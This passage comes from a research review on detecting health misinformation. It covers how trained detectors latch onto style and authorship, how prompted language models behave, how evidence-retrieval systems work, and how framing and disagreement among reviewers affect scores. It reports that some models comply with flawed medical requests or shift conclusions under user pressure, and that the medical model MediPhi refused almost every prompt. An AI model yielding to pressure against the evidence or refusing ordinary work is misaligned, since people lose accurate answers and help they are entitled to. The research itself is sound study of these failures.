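A more basic problem is that all 500 texts are labelled "misinformation". A detector that flagged every text would make no errors on this test, whereas the trained BERT made 15. The study tested no accurate machine-written texts, so it can't show whether the detector would wrongly flag an accurate leaflet that a clinic had drafted with a language model. The 98% accuracy doesn't measure this either, because it comes from the same-source test.

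### Health articles from newer generators

*From Generation to Detection* provides MM-Health, a dataset of true and false health articles. People wrote 5,791 of them, and five open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, wrote the other 28,955. GPT-4o summarised the topic of each human-written article, and each of the five models then wrote a new article from the summary. About four in five articles are labelled "reliable".

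The study tested only prompted language models, so it can't show what a detector would learn from these data. Without any examples in the prompt, GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 0.334 on the unreliable human-written texts and 0.183 on the unreliable machine-written ones. These scores appear to come from test sets with only one label, and in that case they are much lower than the share of articles the model got right. The F1 for the absent label is zero, so if the model flags a share r of the unreliable articles,

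macro-F1 = r / (1 + r)

By this formula, GPT-4o flagged about 50% of the unreliable human-written texts and 22% of the machine-written ones. For GPT-4o mini, a smaller version, the shares would be 49% and 12%. Both models passed nearly all the reliable articles, whether written by humans or machines.

These models thus erred in the same direction as the detector in *Synthetic Lies*, and much more often. But the rewriting may have removed some of the false claims. Each machine-written article kept the label of its original, although the model that wrote it was given only a summary. If the summary of an unreliable article left out its false claim, the new article could be accurate, and classifying it as reliable would be correct. Five people proficient in English removed low-quality texts, but this is not a medical check. Some of the original labels were also doubtful, because two of the dataset's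 sources, ReCOVery and MMCoVaR, label articles by publisher.

### The four-cell test

A test that separates truth from authorship needs both true and false texts from people and from a machine. A detector of false claims should flag all the false texts, and an authorship detector would flag all the machine-written ones. If the test had only true human-written texts and false machine-written ones, the two detectors would get the same score.

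The next table gives the share of texts that three of the trained detectors flagged in each cell. A dash means the comparison between human and machine text did not include that group.

| Detector | False, human | False, machine | True, human | True, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, celebrity news | 78.0% | 99.9% | 19.1% | 75.8% |
| COVID-Twitter-BERT, health | 99.6% | 94.6% | – | – |
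| BERT with mixed training data, health | – | 97.0% | – | – |

In the first row, the detector flagged false human-written articles 59 percentage points more often than true ones, but for machine-written articles the difference was only 24 points. It could therefore partly distinguish true from false in machine text, or at least the paraphrases from the invented articles. On average, changing an article from true to false raised the share flagged by 41.5 points, and changing its author from a person to a machine raised it by 39.3 points, so the detector was almost as sensitive to who had written an article as to whether it was true. The two health detectors can't be analysed this way because the table has no flag rates for true texts.

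Researchers could build such a test for health by first pairing true claims, such as "Honey is unsafe for babies under 12 months", with false counterparts. People and several language models would each write a short post for every claim, following the same instructions on length, format and tone. The models would have to produce the true and false posts in the same way, since a detector could otherwise learn the difference between paraphrasing and inventing. Medical reviewers who didn't know who wrote each post or its intended label would check the posts and remove any in which the model had corrected the false claim or got the true one wrong.

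Researchers should also keep some topics and at least one language model out of training, and report all four rates on this held-out data, because an average can hide a large change in one group. When Su, Cardie and Nakov tested a RoBERTa detector trained on human-written celebrity news on political news, its accuracy fell by 52 points on true human-written articles but by only 6 points on true machine-written ones.

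Many real texts are neither entirely human-written nor entirely machine-generated. A nurse may draft a post and ask a language model to correct it, or a doctor may edit a leaflet written by a model. Researchers could add a third category for such texts, with a true and a false version of each. If a detector passed the nurse's accurate draft but flagged the corrected version, it would be flagging her use of the model rather than misinformation.

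## Tests of prompted language models and evidence-checking systems

The detectors in the four-cell table were all trained on labelled misinformation, so they could learn the style that went with each label. Two other kinds of system can work without such training. A prompted language model judges a text using what it learned in general pre-training, while an evidence-checking system looks up medical sources and compares the claim with them. Neither can learn Constraint's link between official style and truth without training on Constraint. However, a language model may still associate a clinical tone with truth because the two so often appear together in its pre-training data, and an evidence-checking system needs a way to identify reliable pages.

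### Prompted models in the rewriting experiments

Besides the trained detectors, Wan and colleagues tested two prompted models, Mistral and Llama 3, on the rewritten posts. The table gives their average accuracy over the 16 collections.

| Rewriting | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original posts) | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| General | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| Sentiment | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Tone | 54.3% | 56.4% |
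| Word choice | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| Author's age | 54.5% | 53.8% |
| Author's gender | 53.0% | 53.6% |

The trained DeBERTa detector, by contrast, fell from 80.2% to 6.4% in the word-choice test. Wan and colleagues conclude that prompted models are robust to shortcuts and suggest that they capture deeper meaning. The prompted models avoid such a large drop, but their stability is weak evidence that they understand the claims.

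The prompted models were given no training posts, so they could not have learned a link between rewriting and labels for the test to reverse. A fairer comparison is with DeBERTa's results when the rewriting was unrelated to the labels. In that case, DeBERTa lost between 2.5 and 6 points on the two health collections, similar to Llama 3's average losses over all 16 collections.

The prompted models also had little accuracy to lose. On a balanced test, guessing gives 50%. If a model knows the answer for a share k of the posts and guesses the rest,

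accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2

By this formula, Llama 3's accuracy, corrected for guessing, fell from 17.6% on the original posts to 5.2% after sentiment rewriting, a relative drop of about 70%. Wan and colleagues report the same change as a 10.6% drop because they divide by total accuracy, which includes correct guesses. Mistral's corrected accuracy was only 7.8% on the original posts.

Averaging can also hide a preference for a style. Wan and colleagues averaged the trained detectors' scores from opposite pairings of style and label. Suppose they did the same for a prompted model that flags posts in simple words more often. It flags 70% of false posts and 50% of true posts in simple words, and 50% of false posts and 30% of true posts in complex words. Its accuracy is 70% when the false posts have simple words and the true ones complex words, and 50% with the opposite pairing. The average is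 60%, the same as for a model that flags 60% of false posts and 40% of true ones whatever their wording, so only the separate scores would distinguish the two models.

Llama 3 lost about five points on the age and gender versions, whose wording hardly changed, but only about two on the tone and word-choice versions, so its losses don't match the visible changes in style either. These results are harder to interpret because the Llama model that did the rewriting often refused to rewrite misinformation when the prompt specified an author's age or gender.

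### False claims in clinical notes and Reddit posts

In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues looked for effects of format and rhetoric in medical texts. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that they sent more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and several models with extra medical training. Mount Sinai, the institution behind the study, gives nine models and over a million prompts in its announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?* The false claims came from real hospital discharge letters to which doctors had added false recommendations, health myths on Reddit, and invented cases that doctors had checked. One added recommendation was to drink a glass of cold milk every day to soothe the oesophagus.

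With neutral prompts, the models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge letters but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites the study as evidence of "clinical language shielding", in which medical wording makes a false claim seem credible. The gap fits that explanation, but the letters and Reddit posts also contained different claims. The Reddit myths may be so well known that the models were trained on corrections of them, whereas doctors made up the false recommendations for the letters. One false sentence may also be harder to notice among the many correct ones in a letter. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would need to put the same false claim in both a letter and a Reddit post.

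The study's test of rhetoric comes closer to an invariance test, because it justified the false claims with ten different logical fallacies. When the prompt said that many people supported a claim, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points on average. Acceptance rose with two of the fallacies, when the prompt said that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the claim and when it warned that ignoring the claim could have serious medical consequences.

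A shortcut could produce the fall in acceptance that Dennstädt calls paradoxical. A model might treat an appeal to popularity as a sign of falsehood, which would help it reject false claims but might also lead it to reject true ones, such as "Many people agree that vaccination prevents measles". To test this, researchers would have to add the same justifications to true claims, because a lower acceptance rate for false claims could reflect either better judgement or a general tendency to reject claims. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted 0% of the false claims because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

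Among the models that did answer, GPT-4o was the most resistant, accepting 10.6% of the false claims overall. Several others, including the small Gemma-3-4b-it, accepted more than 60%. Some of the medical models did much worse than GPT-4o, so additional medical training did not reliably keep a model from accepting false medical claims.

Trusting a discharge letter more than a Reddit post can be reasonable, since most recommendations in real letters are presumably sound. But as with source-level labels, a model that relies on the format will miss the occasional error in a letter, which is what a hospital would want it to find.

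A wrong answer does not prove that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that language models often comply with illogical medical requests even when they have the knowledge to recognise the flaw. A model might therefore reject a false claim when asked whether it is true, but repeat it when asked to summarise a letter containing it.

### WhatsApp messages and examples in the prompt

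*WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* tested six language models on the same 950 Brazilian messages as its trained classifiers. Each prompt included eight labelled examples, so the models had a little of the information a trained detector gets. Macro-F1 was 0.786 for GPT-5.1, 0.780 for GPT-5.2, 0.744 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.734 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A smaller Llama model scored 0.503. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored 0.383, lower than the score from labelling every message as not misleading.

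The best of the trained classifiers, logistic regression on Qwen embeddings, had a macro-F1 of 0.791, almost the same as GPT-5.1's, but the two models made different errors. The counts in the table are derived from each model's average rates.

| | Logistic regression | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading messages flagged (of 286) | 202 | 267 |
| Other messages flagged (of 664) | 82 | 173 |
| Recall | 70.7% | 93.5% |
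| Precision | 71.1% | 60.7% |

GPT-5.1 missed 19 misleading messages instead of 84, but raised 91 more false alarms. The study recommends it for screening, where a missed message matters more than an unnecessary check. Some of its false alarms may be defensible, because the study labelled 84 messages "not misinformation" when its four medical annotators were evenly split on them.

Emotional language probably caused some of the other errors. At least four of the six prompted models must have been among the 18 that misjudged the angry message in capitals. Seventeen models wrongly flagged a message about riots in Belgium that mentioned "genocidal vaccines", although that phrase could reasonably count as a false claim. Seventeen also flagged a polite recommendation to watch a report featuring two scientists. The study suggests that models react to inflammatory language and appeals to scientific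 authority even when a message makes no explicit false claim. As with the trained classifiers, nobody tested this explanation by rewriting the messages.

GPT-4o made the opposite error in *From Generation to Detection*, where it rated most of the unreliable machine-written articles as reliable. A model that rated calm, formal prose as reliable and emotional prose as unreliable would make both kinds of error. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different models, languages and prompts.

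The examples in a prompt could introduce their own shortcut. If the misleading ones all contained exclamation marks, a model could use exclamation marks to judge the next message. In the study, Llama 3.1 improved clearly with the first few examples but little after about eight. This suggests that the model quickly picks up cues that distinguish the classes, but those cues could be the doctors' criteria or the style of the examples. Researchers could test this by replacing the examples with calm false messages and excited true ones. If the model then flagged fewer excited messages, it had been relying on the style of the original examples.

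### How an evidence-checking system works

Applied to the vitamin C post from the measles example, an evidence-checking system would work in four steps:

1. **Extract the claim.** The system reduces the post to "Taking 2 g of vitamin C a day protects against measles as well as vaccination does."
2. **Retrieve sources.** It searches a collection of medical articles or web pages for passages about vitamin C, measles and vaccination.
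3. **Judge each passage.** A verification model decides whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it.
4. **Combine the verdicts.** The system counts or weights these decisions and gives an overall answer.

The first step extracts the claim, which removes most surface cues, such as capitals and exclamation marks. It can also remove part of the claim. If the system shortened "may ease symptoms" to "eases symptoms", it would check a claim that the writer never made.

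The last step depends on which sources the system treats as reliable. Suppose it finds two supplement shops that support the vitamin C claim and one review of clinical trials that refutes it. A simple majority vote would label the claim true. The system could give the review more weight, but then it needs a way to recognise reliable pages, which raises the same difficulties as the medical page classifiers.

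### Searching for health evidence

In *A Multistage Retrieval System for Health-related Misinformation Detection*, Fernández-Pichel, Losada and Pichel built a system that performs several of these steps and tested it on the 2020 Health Misinformation Track of TREC, a series of shared tasks on search. The documents are web news from January to April 2020, and the questions have the form "Can X cure COVID-19?", sometimes with "prevent", "worsen", "cause" or "help" instead of "cure". One task is to find every page that contradicts the correct answer, and the other is to rank credible, correct pages above incorrect ones.

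The system first ranks pages with BM25, a standard formula that scores a page D by how often it contains the words qᵢ of a query:

score = Σ IDF(qᵢ) × tfᵢ / (tfᵢ + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg))

Here tfᵢ is the number of times the word occurs on the page, IDF is larger for rarer words, L is the page's length and L_avg is the average page length. The team set k₁ to 0.9 and b to 0.4. On a page of average length, a word that occurs once contributes 1 / 1.9 = 0.53 times its IDF, and a word that occurs ten times contributes 10 / 10.9 = 0.92 times.

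BM25 scores text by its relevance to a query, regardless of whether the text is true. For the query "Can vitamin C cure COVID-19?", it gives the same score to "Doctors say vitamin C will cure COVID-19" and "Doctors deny vitamin C will cure COVID-19", because the two sentences have the same length and contain the same query words.

In the second stage, a neural network called T5 finds the most relevant passages in the top 100 pages and reorders the pages accordingly. This moved more helpful pages and fewer harmful ones toward the top. The third stage estimates how reliable each passage is, and the fourth combines all the scores. Simply adding up scores or ranks worked at least as well as training a model to combine them.

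For the third stage, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues compared classifiers trained on labelled pages with textual similarity methods that need no such training. The similarity methods did better, which the team attributes to a shortage of training data. A trained credibility classifier also helped little in the health-search experiment by Zhang, Naderi and colleagues.

The track's organisers supplied the correct answer to each question because they had in mind a searcher who already knows the medical consensus, such as a moderator looking for posts to remove. Good results on this track therefore show that a system can find pages on a given side of a question, but not that it can work out which side is right.

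### Sources that look reliable

Fernández-Pichel and colleagues note that technical terms and formal constructions can accompany higher-quality and often more reliable content. A system that uses this link to choose its sources could rank a false page written like a journal article above an accurate patient forum. Tone would then still affect the result, through the retrieved pages instead of the original post.

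A language model that reads the retrieved pages could make the same mistake. In the study by Omar and colleagues, models accepted nearly half of the false recommendations in discharge letters, and they might accept a retrieved page written in clinical prose just as readily. Researchers could test this by rewriting a retrieved page in several styles without changing its findings. If the system's verdict on the claim changed, it had relied on the page's style.

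### Verdicts from the claim alone

A verification model can also classify claims without using the evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster and colleagues trained classifiers on only the claims from FEVER, a large general dataset that pairs claims with Wikipedia evidence. These partial-input baselines did nearly as well as the best models that used both claims and evidence.

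This can happen, for example, through the wording of the claims. Suppose annotators often write refuted claims by adding "not" to a true sentence, so that 60% of refuted claims and 10% of supported ones contain the word. On a balanced dataset, labeling claims with "not" as refuted and all others as supported would be right 75% of the time.

Schuster and colleagues then built a test in which such cues no longer predicted the verdict, and models trained on FEVER did much worse on it. The test pairs each claim with both supporting and contradicting evidence. For example, such a test could pair "Drug A lowers blood pressure" once with a trial in which blood pressure fell and once with a trial in which it didn't. A model that uses only the claim gives the same verdict both times, so it scores 50%.

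The same kind of test would suit health datasets. The table describes four from the review by Sun and colleagues, each with labels for support, contradiction and cases the evidence doesn't settle.

| Dataset | Source of the claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Written by experts | Scientific abstracts |
| HealthVer | Results from a search engine | Scientific articles |
| Check-COVID | Health news | Scientific articles |
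| CoVERT | Tweets | Scientific articles |

The risk of a wording cue probably depends on where the claims come from. An expert who writes claims with a particular abstract in mind may word supported and refuted ones differently. People who wrote tweets didn't know what label their claims would get, but tweets can still contain cues such as an angry tone. Check-COVID passed Thibault and colleagues' keyword test, which resembles a claim-only test but uses only 40 common words.

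A high claim-only score on health claims may also reflect medical facts learned in pre-training. For example, a model that has learned that smoking causes lung cancer can judge that claim correctly without evidence or wording cues. To separate prior knowledge from surface cues, researchers could compare a pre-trained model with a classifier that only counts words. The word counter is not pre-trained, so any score above chance must come from the wording or topics of the training claims. Any further gain by the pre-trained model could come from medical knowledge or from subtler cues.

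Researchers could also replace the evidence with a passage that contradicts it. A model that checks claims against evidence should then change its verdict. But a model that always did so would label smoking harmless if it retrieved a tobacco company's leaflet making that claim, so developers have to decide how far the evidence should override what the model learned in training.

### Different conclusions from the same trials

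A language model's conclusion can depend on how someone phrases the question, even when the model has the right evidence. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using abstracts of clinical trials from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical research. They asked about the same treatment in positive and negative terms, such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?", where X is a treatment and Y a condition. Other questions quoted a friend, a doctor, an online testimonial or an AI system and asked for the model's opinion.

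The correct answers to a positive question and its negative counterpart can be "yes" and "no", so the researchers compared the conclusions about the trials instead. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer as implying that a medical outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or uncertain. As a baseline, the researchers asked each model the positive question twice.

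The two conclusions agreed in 76.2% of cases when the question was the same and in 72.0% when the framing differed. The effect of framing is statistically clear, but only 4.2 points. Most of the 28% disagreement between positive and negative questions would have occurred anyway, because the models often reached different conclusions when asked the same question again. Comparing only the positive and negative questions would therefore have greatly overstated the effect of wording. Mistakes by Gemini may account for part of the disagreement in both conditions.

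Answers that cited similar trials could still reach different conclusions. The overlap in cited trials was almost as high between answers to differently framed questions as between answers to repeated questions, with a difference of at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reader who checked only whether an answer cited relevant trials would therefore miss the difference in conclusions.

The researchers also tested four-turn conversations. The user first asked how effective or ineffective a treatment was, then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, then suggested a decision, and finally thanked the model for its supposed recommendation. This sustained pressure made the conclusions less consistent than a single question did. The framing effect did not differ significantly between technical and plain language.

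Yun and colleagues cite related studies of models prompted without fixed evidence. In one study, changes in tone, grammar or the patient's demographic details shifted treatment recommendations by 7–9% on average. In another, leading models corrected false assumptions in questions about cancer less than half the time.

### Missing and disputed evidence

A search for evidence can also find nothing useful. If someone makes up a herbal cure for measles today, no trial will have tested it, and the correct label in a dataset such as SciFact would be that the evidence doesn't settle the claim. A system that accepts such claims would let through any false claim too new to have been studied. A system that flags them will also flag accurate early reports of new side effects. Sending them to a person is safer, but leaves the claims that most need checking unclassified by the system.

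Even when evidence exists, qualified people may read it differently. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Annotators first marked sections that contained errors, and GPT-5 looked for errors separately. Medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of which the annotators or GPT-5 had disagreed about. The experts relied on their training, while the fact-checkers had to find published evidence.

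The two groups agreed on whether a section contained an error in 73% of cases, which is only slightly better than chance. Because both groups found errors in most sections, they would have agreed about 68% of the time if they had decided independently at the same rates. Within each group, two medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections both had seen, and two fact-checkers agreed on 67%.

GPT-5 missed about 25% of the errors that medical experts confirmed and 18% of those that fact-checkers confirmed. Its true miss rates may be higher, because 389 of the 834 sections were included only because GPT-5 had flagged them, and the reviewers never saw most of the errors that both GPT-5 and the annotators missed. But GPT-5 also found many errors that the annotators had overlooked. Cecil and Freedman recommend using it to find possible errors but not to make the final decision.

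These sections were deliberately hard cases, so the low agreement doesn't apply to medical claims in general. But when reviewers disagree this much, a system's score depends on who labelled the data.

### Claims that a model may have seen before

A well-known health myth may appear many times in a language model's pre-training data, along with articles that refute it. If the model correctly flags the myth, it may be using medical knowledge, a memorised fact-check or the typical style of a hoax. Memorised fact-checks are useful in practice because old myths keep returning, but they won't help with a new claim. A test made up of famous myths therefore can't show how well the model would handle new claims.

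The WhatsApp study reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Its medical labels are new, so GPT-5.1 is unlikely to have learned them, but the rumours in the messages also circulated elsewhere. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored almost equally, which the study takes as a sign that more recent knowledge matters less than general reasoning. But the messages date from 2020 to 2024, so both models may have been trained on text about the same rumours.

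Rewriting tests remain useful even when a model has seen a claim in training, if researchers compare a calm rewrite of a post with an excited one. Neither rewrite existed when the model was trained, so it cannot recognise the exact wording of either. If researchers instead compare the original post with an excited rewrite, a drop in performance may not be due to style, because a model that recognises the original wording may do worse on any rewrite.

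To test medical judgement, researchers need claims that the model can't have memorised, such as claims about trials published after its training ended. They could write each result in the same four versions as before (true or false, calm or excited) and present them first without the trial report and then with it. Without the report, a model should often be unsure. If it confidently accepted the calm versions, true or false, it would be relying on style. With the report, it should accept the true versions and reject the false ones, whether calm or excited.
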